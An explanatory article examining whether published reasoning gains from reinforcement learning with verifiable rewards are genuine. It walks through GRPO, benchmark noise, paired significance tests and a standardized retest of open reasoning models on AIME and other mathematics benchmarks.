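# Are Reported Reasoning Gains in Language Models Real? Noise, Weak Baselines and Overfitting

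## How reasoning gains are produced and reported

A reasoning gain is a rise in a language model's score on multi-step problems after training meant to make it better at solving them. The problems mostly come from mathematics competitions, because a program can check numerical answers against known ones. Since early 2025, research groups have published many such gains, often with small models and small budgets. Other groups have repeated some of the measurements and found much smaller gains. Few of the critics think the training is useless. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the training method works but that many headline gains still lack proper validation. The dispute is over how much of a published gain reflects better problem solving.

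### Base, instruct and distilled models

Every language model starts as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model is good at continuing text but hasn't been specifically trained to answer questions or to put an answer where a reader expects it. Any later training is called post-training, and an instruct model is one that has been post-trained to follow instructions. Companies often release both versions, as Alibaba did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, two 7-billion-parameter models that appear throughout this literature.

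The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects questions with worked solutions and adjusts the model to assign those solutions higher probability. SFT minimizes the average of −log π(c | q), where π(c | q) is the probability that the model assigns to solution c given question q. The solutions can come from people or from a stronger model. A model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning traces (the step-by-step working before the answer) is called a distilled model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made six distilled models from its reasoning model R1 by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. Many later experiments used the smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as the starting model, to which researchers applied the training they wanted to test.

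The size of a reported gain depends heavily on the starting model. When Tu and colleagues ran a standardized test on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 8.3%, its instruct version 10.1%, and the version distilled from R1 31.2%. A new training method that brings a model's score to 20% would greatly improve the base model but make the distilled one much worse.

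### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

SFT needs a solution to imitate. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a question and its final answer, and the model supplies the solutions itself. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training in which RLVR was the last stage, after SFT and training on preferences. The method is a loop:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with some randomness, so that they differ.
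2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and compares it with the known one. A match earns a reward of 1, anything else 0.
3. The training algorithm makes the answers that beat the group's average more probable and the others less probable.
4. The updated model goes on to the next batch of questions.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they work out what to expect on a given question. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that network and takes the average reward of the group as the expectation. For answer i in a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

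Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean.

If a model samples eight answers to one question and two are right, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then slightly raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, whether or not the individual steps were sound. To keep the update small, GRPO caps the benefit from changing a token's probability too far in one update ("clipping") and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

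The same arithmetic for other outcomes of the eight attempts:

| Right answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A lone success on a hard question gets a strong push, and so does a lone failure on an easy one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. When all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the correctness reward has nothing to teach. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.)

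Group sizes vary with the available compute. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, R1 used 16, and a project limited to four graphics cards and one day used 6. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still uses GRPO with the same advantage formula and right-or-wrong rewards.

The formula rewards a model when the checking program finds the right result in the expected place, regardless of the reasoning that produced it. For mathematics, that place is usually a box around the final answer. A model that solves a problem but writes the result elsewhere earns nothing for correctness, so RLVR trains it to fix its formatting as well as its mathematical errors. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an additional reward, weighted equally with correctness, for enclosing the working in designated tags.

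### The benchmarks and the score

Most of these papers test on the same handful of benchmarks, and some of them are tiny.

| Benchmark | Contents | Problems | One problem is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, AIME 2025 | US high-school competition, one set per year | 30 each | 3.3 points |
| AMC'23 | the easier American Mathematics Competitions | 40 | 2.5 points |
| Minerva | university-level quantitative questions | 272 | 0.4 points |
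| MATH-500 | competition problems at five levels of difficulty | 500 | 0.2 points |

The last benchmark in the usual set is OlympiadBench, a larger collection of olympiad-level problems. Benchmarks with similar names can contain different problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used an AMC set of 83 problems, about twice the size of AMC'23, so scores on the two sets are not interchangeable.

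AIME, the most prominent benchmark, is also the coarsest. It has 30 problems, so each additional problem solved raises a model's score by about 3.3 percentage points, and a ten-point gain amounts to three problems.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of questions that a model answers correctly with one attempt each. Since reasoning models sample their answers with some randomness, a careful evaluator lets the model try each question k times and averages. For one question,

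pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / k

where pᵢ is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 if not, and the benchmark score is the average of this over all questions. A problem that the model gets right in 48 of 64 attempts contributes 0.75. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question on AIME, which makes 1,920 answers for 30 problems, and 16 on MATH. It had found that the alternative, always taking the most probable next token, led to more repetition in long answers and to scores that jumped about between checkpoints (saved states of a model during training).

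*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that developers of open reasoning models had computed pass@1 on AIME 2024 using 1, 4, 5, 16, 32 or 64 attempts. Papers also report majority votes over many attempts, or pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Both tend to be higher than pass@1, so comparing either with a baseline's pass@1 produces an artificial gain.

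### The wave after DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI showed with its o1 model that long chains of reasoning could raise scores substantially, but it did not publish the method. In January 2025, DeepSeek published both a model and an outline of its training. The clearest demonstration was R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying GRPO directly to a base model of 671 billion parameters, with no SFT first. Its average pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. That gain of 62 points, or nearly 19 of 30 problems, is far larger than sampling luck could produce.

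DeepSeek released the weights of its models but not the training data or the full configuration, so other groups tried to reproduce what was missing. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many projects that existed by May 2025. Its overview of RLVR replications lists fifteen models besides DeepSeek's own, trained with GRPO, PPO or newly named variants. Nearly all fifteen started from a Qwen model, or from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled. The SFT projects in the survey used between 817 and 1.4 million examples.

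Experiments on small models were cheap, which explains part of the rush. By DeepSeek's estimate, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero cost about $202,000 in computing time, on top of a base model that few organizations could afford to build. Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, started from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and needed $42. At that price a university group could try an idea in a day and have results the next morning, and many did. The claims also grew stranger. Wu and colleagues describe papers that reported large gains from a few labelled examples, from no labels, or even from random rewards. By then it was reasonable to ask whether the small-model gains were the same kind of thing as R1-Zero's 62-point gain.

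### What a reported gain can contain

A reported gain is a subtraction:

reported gain = measured score of the trained model − measured score of the baseline

The baseline is normally the starting model, but in a paper that proposes a new algorithm, it may be a model trained with the old one. Each measured score equals the model's true score plus some error, so the reported gain equals the true difference plus the error in the new model's score minus the error in the baseline's. If researchers score the baseline five points too low, the paper reports five points of gain that training didn't produce. Authors have much less reason to spend a week getting the best score out of the baseline than out of their own model.

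The difference between the two numbers can contain any of the following:

- chance, because a model answers differently on every run and 30 problems are a small sample of the problems an examiner might have set;
- an underscored baseline, for instance because the evaluators gave the starting model an unsuitable prompt or cut off its answers, or because they trained the rival method badly;
- answer format, where the model could solve the problems before training and has now learned to put the result where the checker looks;
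- memorized problems, where the benchmark was in the model's training data and the new training helps the model to recall it;
- selection on the test set, where researchers compare several checkpoints or settings on the benchmark itself and publish the best;
- better problem solving, which is what readers take the whole number to mean.

These parts need different remedies. Running each model more times reduces the chance variation that comes from sampling but doesn't address memorized problems, since a model that has memorized an answer can give it on every run. Testing on new problems addresses memorization but doesn't fix a badly prompted baseline.

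The $42 experiment shows how hard it is to separate the parts of a reported gain using a published table. Dang and Ngo report that accuracy rose from 28.8% to 46.7% on AIME 2024 and from 63% to 80% on AMC'23. The AIME gain is 17.9 points, or a little over five of the 30 problems. But the two results come from different models. Open-RS3 scored 46.7% on AIME and 72.5% on AMC'23, while Open-RS2 scored 80% on AMC'23 but 30.0% on AIME, only 1.2 points above the starting model. Both had trained for 50 steps on the same 7,000 problems, with somewhat different rewards, and Open-RS3 scored lower than Open-RS2 on all four of the other benchmarks. A real jump in ability could show up only on the 30 AIME problems, but luck is the more natural explanation.

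The baseline scores came from other papers, so they and the Open-RS scores did not share a test setup. They probably came from different numbers of runs too. The baseline score of 28.8% on 30 problems equals 8.64 problems, which is possible only as an average over several runs. The AIME and AMC'23 scores of all three Open-RS models correspond to whole numbers of problems (46.7% is 14 out of 30), as single runs would. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 attempts per problem for these models, but six averages over 32 attempts are very unlikely to all be whole numbers of problems.

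Checkpoint selection may also have contributed to the reported gains. Dang and Ngo plotted AMC'23 and MATH-500 accuracy throughout training. Accuracy rose within the first 50 to 100 steps and fell after 150 to 200, and they took their final checkpoints from steps 50 and 100. None of this proves that the training had no effect. Testing that required running the starting model and the trained models many times under identical conditions, which Hochlehnert and colleagues did the same year.

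## How far a benchmark score moves by chance

A rise of five AIME problems, like the one in the $42 experiment, may be luck. Formulas from ordinary experimental statistics show how likely chance alone is to produce a rise that large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set them out for language models because developers tended to print the highest score in bold without testing whether chance could explain the lead.

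### Prediction noise and data noise

A benchmark score varies by chance for two reasons. The model may solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next, which is called prediction noise. The choice of problems adds data noise, since another 30 problems of the same kind might have been easier or harder for the model.

The two add up exactly if one measures them as variances (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). Let pᵢ be the probability that the model solves problem i, and p the average of pᵢ over all the problems the examiners might have set. The law of total variance then gives

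p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p)²

The left side is the total variance of one right-or-wrong answer to a randomly chosen problem. The first term on the right is the prediction variance, which is largest when the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. The second is the data variance, which is largest when the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest.

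Three imaginary models, all with a true accuracy of 30%, show how differently the same total can divide:

| Model | Prediction variance | Data variance | Total | Standard deviation of reruns on the same 30 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance on every problem | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 8.4 points |
| Certain on 20% of problems, even chance on 20%, hopeless on 60% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 4.1 points |
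| Certain on 30% of problems, hopeless on 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

The last model gets the same score every time, but that score still depends on which 30 problems were chosen. Another set could easily contain twelve that the model can solve, or six. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example, in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The number of correct answers from a model with 50% accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 across different sets of 100 questions, so a lead of 2 is very little evidence that the second model is better.

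Data noise matters for a paper on reasoning because the paper makes a claim about problems outside its benchmark. As Wang points out, data noise is irrelevant if the aim is to pass one particular test, such as a driving-theory exam with published questions. The population of possible problems is, as Miller says, hypothetical and unseen, and nobody drew the AIME problems at random from a larger set. Treating them as a sample is still fairly realistic, since a new set of AIME problems appears every year.

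### The standard error of a score and of a difference

The standard error is the standard deviation that a measured score would have if one could repeat the whole measurement, with new problems and new answers. For one run on n problems it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 30% accuracy on the 30 AIME problems, the standard error is √(0.21 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured 30% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 14% to 46%.

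A gain inherits the errors of both scores. If one treats the two measurements as independent (an unpaired comparison), the variances add:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For two models near 30% on AIME, this is 8.4 × √2 = 11.8 points. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would differ by that much only one time in twenty. On AIME the threshold is 23 points, or seven problems. Larger benchmarks do better, though perhaps by less than one would hope:

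| Benchmark | Problems | Standard error of one run at 30% | Significant unpaired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 8.4 | 23.2 |
| AMC'23 | 40 | 7.2 | 20.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 together | 60 | 5.9 | 16.4 |
| Minerva | 272 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

Standard errors shrink as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. The small distilled models score around 85% on MATH-500, where a difference of 4.4 points between two scores is enough to be statistically significant.

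R1-Zero's gain of 62 points is well above the AIME threshold. The 17.9-point gain that Dang and Ngo reported would not exceed it if both scores came from single runs. In that case, the comparison alone would not be enough to tell a sizable improvement from none.

Very few RLVR papers report intervals that include data noise. *STEPS* (2026), a paper on a training method called self-distillation, reports bootstrap intervals. It repeatedly draws a new set of problems at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score each time. A GRPO-trained model scored 77.1% on AIME 2024, with a 95% interval from 62.7% to 89.4%. On MATH-500 it scored 97.3%, with an interval from 96.0% to 98.5%. The AIME interval is about eleven times as wide, so the paper avoids treating gaps on AIME alone as significant.

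### Twenty runs of the same models

Anyone can observe prediction noise directly by running a finished model again with a different evaluation seed (the random number that fixes which answers the model samples). Hochlehnert and colleagues did this 20 times for each of nine models. Three of the models had 7 billion parameters and six had 1.5 billion. The six were the smallest R1 distillation and five models that other groups had made from it by reinforcement learning, including the three Open-RS models. They tested every model on AIME 2024, AMC'23 and MATH-500, with the same sampling settings and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer.

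The paper describes a "surprisingly high standard deviation" of 5 to 15 points across seeds on the two small benchmarks. The upper figure can't be right as a standard deviation. The variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) of one answer is at most 0.25, so the average of 30 independent answers has a standard deviation of at most √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points, and reaches that only if the model has an even chance of solving every problem. For the 40 problems of AMC'23, the maximum is 7.9 points.

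The 15 points are most likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. A caption in the same paper refers only to variation of up to 15% on AIME and up to 13% on AMC'23. If the scores from 20 runs follow a bell curve, the best and worst are typically about 3.7 standard deviations apart, so a standard deviation of 4 points would produce a gap of about 15. The paper's later results, based on ten runs per model, are consistent with this interpretation. Their standard deviations on AIME 2024 range from 0 to 8.9 points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation scores 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

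Independence is an assumption, and it would fail if something affected all the answers in a run together. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* found signs of this on AIME 2025, where a statistical model that allowed for extra variation fitted repeated runs markedly better than one that didn't. Standard error bars would then be too narrow, although the ranking of the systems hardly changed. Extra variation could push a standard deviation above 9.1, but there is no sign of this in the ten-run figures from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

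The slip in wording matters because readers may use the number to judge other papers. If the standard deviation were 15 points, a ten-run average would still be uncertain by 4.7 points. With the measured standard deviation of 4.8 points, the uncertainty is 1.5 points, so averaging ten runs is much more useful.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds on small benchmarks, based on resampling their own runs. They computed many averages of one run, of two runs, and so on up to ten, and looked at how much the averages varied. The variation was extreme with one run, still large with two, and much smaller by ten. Ten is not a sharp cutoff, because the standard deviation of an average of K runs falls smoothly, as 1/√K, but each run beyond ten reduces it only slightly.

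### What averaging cannot remove

More runs reduce prediction noise only. If a model answers each of n problems K times, the standard error of its average score is

SE = √((data variance + prediction variance / K) / n)

In the published numbers for the small R1 distillation, one AIME run at 28.7% accuracy has a total standard error of 8.3 points. Prediction noise alone would give a standard error of 4.8 points. Because variances add, data noise alone would give roughly √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points.

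| Runs averaged | Prediction noise alone | Prediction and data noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 |

The two columns support different claims. With ten runs each, a gap of only about 4 points is enough to show that one of two such models is better on these 30 problems. But the extra runs barely reduce the uncertainty of each score as a measure of ability in competition mathematics generally. The "±" beside an averaged score usually refers to prediction noise, as in the tables of Hochlehnert and colleagues, and a reader who takes it for the whole error will be far too confident.

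Miller considers a case where problem difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. The prediction variance is then 1/6 and the data variance 1/12. Two answers per problem cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. He advises against adding answers once the prediction variance divided by K, the number of answers per problem, is much smaller than the data variance.

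Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit most directly in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, running 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, under two prompts. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. For the R1 distillation in the table above, the figure is 19%. The gain is limited because, on about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five, leaving no variation between runs to average out. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was a low 0.3, so the limit may be higher in reasoning evaluations, which typically use 0.6 or more.

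Repeated attempts at the same problem should not be pooled as if each were a separate problem. DeepSeek's 1,920 AIME answers include 64 attempts at each problem, so putting them all into the formula for one run, with n = 1,920, gives a misleading standard error of about 1 point. Zhou and colleagues found that with only five runs, pooling made intervals half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about the fixed set, it made them twice as wide as necessary, because it counted differences in difficulty as run-to-run luck. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

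Repeated answers to one problem are an example of what statisticians call a cluster, a group of results that tend to rise and fall together. Miller's formula for such data adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If the items in a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel and the error stays the same. If the model always gets them all right or all wrong, the whole cluster counts as a single item. The clustered error was 1.9 times the naive error on MGSM, which has 250 grade-school problems, each in ten languages, and three times the naive error on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage.

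Lowering the temperature makes reruns agree more closely, but Miller warns against lowering it for that purpose. The model then always solves some problems and always fails others, which turns prediction noise into data noise that averaging reruns cannot remove.

### Comparing models question by question

Data noise is a smaller obstacle for a comparison than for a single score. The baseline and the trained model normally take the same test, and an unlucky selection of hard problems lowers both scores. An unpaired calculation ignores this and treats them like two students who sat different exams. A paired comparison takes the difference dᵢ between the two models' scores on each problem and works out the standard error from those differences:

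SE(paired) = √(Var(d) / n), where Var(d) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance Cov(A, B) is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same problems, and the larger it is, the smaller the error. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra computing, but it does require per-problem results, which most papers don't publish.

Suppose a starting model solves 9 of the 30 AIME problems and the trained model solves 14, with one run each. The gain is 16.7 points, which is below the 24-point margin for significance in an unpaired calculation. If the trained model solved seven problems that the starting model missed, and missed two that the starting model solved, the paired standard error is 9.5 points and the margin drops to 18.7, so the gain is still not significant.

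With so few problems, it is safer to count the ones on which the two models differ. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) does this with an exact version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If neither model is better, each of these problems is equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. A split of seven to two, or one at least as lopsided in either direction, then has a probability of 18%, far above the usual 5% limit. Five gains and no losses would come to 6.25%, and six gains and no losses to 3.1%. So in a two-sided test with one run per model, a gain on AIME must be at least six problems, or 20 points, to be significant, and a six-problem gain is significant only if the trained model fails no problem that it solved before training.

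Pairing two models' answers question by question helps most when the models are nearly identical. Kübler and colleagues, at Amazon, studied whether compressing a model to make it cheaper damages it. A compressed model and its original might each be about 50% accurate and disagree on only 10% of questions. Ignoring the pairing would then overstate the standard error of the difference between their scores by a factor of about 2.2. In one of their cases, the paired test detected a drop of 0.79 points across several large benchmarks. Chance alone would produce so lopsided a result about once in 60,000 times.

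The same approach can also work on AIME with enough problems and runs. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a base model, a version trained with reinforcement learning, and an experimental condition called RL-REPLACE, using 16 answers per problem. On the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, RL-REPLACE was more accurate than the base model on 26 and less accurate on 4, a split that would almost never arise by chance if each were equally likely to do better on a problem. RL-REPLACE was more accurate than the trained model on 11 problems and less accurate on 13, which is no evidence of a difference between them.

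### Wang's measurements across model pairs

Pairing removes the effect of question difficulty that the two models share, and averaging removes the luck of sampling. Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured how much each one helps with real models. His all-pairs method takes question-level results for many models on the same benchmark and computes the paired standard error for every pair. Where there are several answers per question, it also splits that error into prediction noise and data noise. He leaves out pairs whose scores are so far apart that the difference is not in doubt. The results cover more than 100,000 pairs on many benchmarks.

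HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows what the two remedies achieve for typical models near 50% accuracy:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired and averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

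Averaging or pairing alone lowers the detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging alone leaves both models' data noise, and pairing alone leaves their prediction noise. For example, pairing two runs of the same model cancels the data noise completely, but the difference between their scores still has twice the prediction variance of one run.

Wang's main empirical finding is that paired prediction noise usually exceeds paired data noise. On MATH-500, where he had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the data part of the paired standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. It was about a sixth of the prediction part when he compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on 500 software-repair tasks. With one answer per question, one run led the other by 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically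 significant. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

Zhou and colleagues found that repetition helps very little, but they were measuring the error of single scores, where differences in difficulty between questions dominate. Pairing removes most of those differences, so prediction noise makes up most of the remaining error and repetition becomes worthwhile. Temperature also affects which kind of noise is larger. On a code-reasoning benchmark, Wang found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

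The total was so regular that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference with one answer per question is roughly the standard error of one model's score. Wang explains this with a simple model in which both systems have the same chance of success on any given question, and that chance is near 0% or 100% for many questions and in between for fewer. Formally, the chances follow a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the average accuracy. The prediction variance of each model is then p(1 − p)/2, so two models together have p(1 − p), the same as the total variance of one.

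For AIME at 30% accuracy, the rule lowers the threshold from 23 points to about 16. If data noise on AIME were also half as large as prediction noise, as it is on MATH-500, ten runs per model would lower the threshold to about 9. The last figure is an extrapolation and depends on how similar the problems' difficulty is for the two models.

Passing the threshold on one occasion is also easier than being sure of passing it. Miller gives a formula for the smallest true difference δ that an experiment will detect with a chosen probability, known as its power. For a 5% significance level and 80% power,

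δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n)

where ω² is the paired data variance and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction variances. For a test of 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten reduces δ from 13.2 to 7.5 points. His value for ω², 1/9, contains a small slip, since the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes gives 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8. With the 30 problems of AIME in place of the 198, they become 33 and 17. Under these assumptions, a research group with a method that truly adds 10 points would usually fail to detect it on AIME 2024, even with ten runs per model.

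Wang's regularities have exceptions, including multiple-choice tests on which models score close to guessing, and all his data come from tests with right and wrong answers. He also cautions that, with enough runs, a model that is right 61% of the time on every question is significantly better than one that is right 60% of the time, though the difference may be useless. If both took a majority vote over many answers to true-or-false questions, both would score 100%.

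Every point on a graph of scores during training also uses the same questions, so when one method's curve stays above another's at every checkpoint, the checkpoints are not independent repetitions of the result. The graph shows prediction noise but not data noise. None of the calculations in this section include the variation that would appear if the researchers trained the same model again from the start.

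### When the normal approximation fails

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. Its use is justified by the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, whatever the individual results look like. Thirty right-or-wrong answers are not many, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the theorem are unreliable, and usually too narrow, for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

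The failure is easiest to see when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 15 problems of one AIME paper, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error, which implies that the model could never fail such a problem. If it solves 14 of the 15, the interval runs from 81% to 106%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems when they computed intervals for published model results on the second AIME paper of 2025. Bootstrap intervals also have zero width after a perfect score, because resampling it only produces more perfect scores.

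They also ran simulations with known true accuracies, drawn at random between 0 and 1. They generated artificial results for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often on smaller tests. When they compared two models on the same questions, the intervals from all the non-Bayesian methods they tried, including the ordinary paired formula, contained the true value much less often than intended on small tests.

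Miller partly disagrees. He recommends the theorem and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases, but he has tests with many questions in mind. Wang considers the approximation adequate above about 100 questions. Nobody in this debate defends the approximation for 30 questions, so the AIME thresholds above are best read as approximate and, if anything, too lenient.

The alternatives take one line of code. The Wilson interval shifts the estimate toward 50% and widens the interval when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For 9 right answers out of 30, it runs from 17% to 48%, where the standard formula gives 14% to 46%. A Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely and updates on the results, giving a Beta distribution whose parameters are the number of right answers plus 1 and the number of wrong answers plus 1. For a perfect score on 15 problems,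 both methods put the lower limit at about 79%.

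## Published reasoning models retested under one protocol

Open-RS3, a model trained for $42, has a published score of 46.7% on AIME 2024. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran it ten times, it averaged 29.7%. Its starting model averaged 28.7% in the same test, so the gain was one point rather than the nearly 18 points published. The researchers tested dozens of other open models the same way. Many of the gains from reinforcement learning were small, but some held up. The researchers' most striking claim about these gains goes further than their data support.

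### The protocol

Every model ran in the same software container on rented machines with one A100 graphics card each. The program vLLM generated the answers, and LightEval supplied the prompts, extracted the final results and graded them. The retest ran each model ten times on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC'23, with different evaluation seeds, and three times on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, because prediction noise is already low on these larger benchmarks. The final version of the paper, from October 2025, raises the recommended minimum for small benchmarks from ten seeds to 30, but the retest stayed at ten to save computing time.

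The researchers also tuned two sampling settings for each model, temperature and top-p. Top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the total probability. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation did best at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.7, and Open-RS3 at 0.5 and 0.9. Using the same settings for every model would have favored the models they happened to suit, and in earlier trials changing the temperature alone had moved scores by up to 15 points. Those trials used AIME 2024, AMC'23 and MATH-500, which are also in the retest, so the chosen settings may raise all the models' scores slightly. The researchers tuned the baselines the same way, so most of that increase should cancel out when the gains are calculated.

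The case for using one type of machine is weaker than the paper suggests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.3% on AIME 2024 on the researchers' own cluster and 11.3% on the rented machines, although both used A100 cards and the same container. OpenThinker2-7B averaged 53.0% on one type of card and 57.1% on another. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that hardware and software cause unavoidable differences of 2 to 5 points. But chance could account for a good part of both gaps. They were picked from many comparisons, and if the scores are ten-run averages, as most AIME scores in the paper are, the gaps are 2.4 and 1.9 standard errors.

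The same goes for the grading software. The researchers ran two models through LightEval and a rival program, with three seeds each. The R1 distillation scored 26.6% with both programs. S1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces, scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other, a difference of less than two standard errors.

### Results by starting model

The AIME 2024 averages below are in percent. "Alibaba's post-training" stands for the company's own instruct models.

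| Starting model | Its score | Training applied | Scores after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, 1.5B | 28.7 | RLVR | Open-RS3 29.7, Open-RS2 31.3, II-Thought 32.0, STILL-3 34.7, FastCuRL 36.3, DeepScaleR 37.0, Nemotron-RR 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 8.0 | RLVR | SimpleRL-Zoo 14.0, Open Reasoner Zero 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 8.0 | Alibaba's post-training | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 | SFT on reasoning traces | s1.1 19.0, Bespoke-Stratos 20.3, OpenThinker 30.5, OpenR1 48.3, OpenThinker2 53.0, OpenThinker3 66.7 |
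| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 8.0 | RLVR | DAPO 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 8.0 | Alibaba's post-training | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 15.7 | SFT on reasoning traces | Sky-T1 37.0, Bespoke-Stratos 37.7, LIMO 57.8, s1.1 61.3, OpenThinker 68.5, OpenThinker2 71.3 |

Most of the early models trained from the R1 distillation gained little, and Hochlehnert and colleagues count only DeepScaleR and FastCuRL as significantly better than the distillation on many benchmarks. Two other models, both called L1, didn't beat it at all, but this is unsurprising because their developers had trained them to give shorter answers. A later model, Nemotron-RR, gained almost 20 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues describe it as one of the first robust improvements on the distillation.

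For four of these models, the paper sets the developers' AIME 2024 score beside the retest:

| Model | Published score | Retest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 | −2.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | −6.1 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 | −6.8 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | −17.0 |

The gains shrank because the trained models scored lower in the retest than published. The baseline score barely changed. Dang and Ngo had listed the R1 distillation at 28.8%, and it scored 28.7% in the retest.

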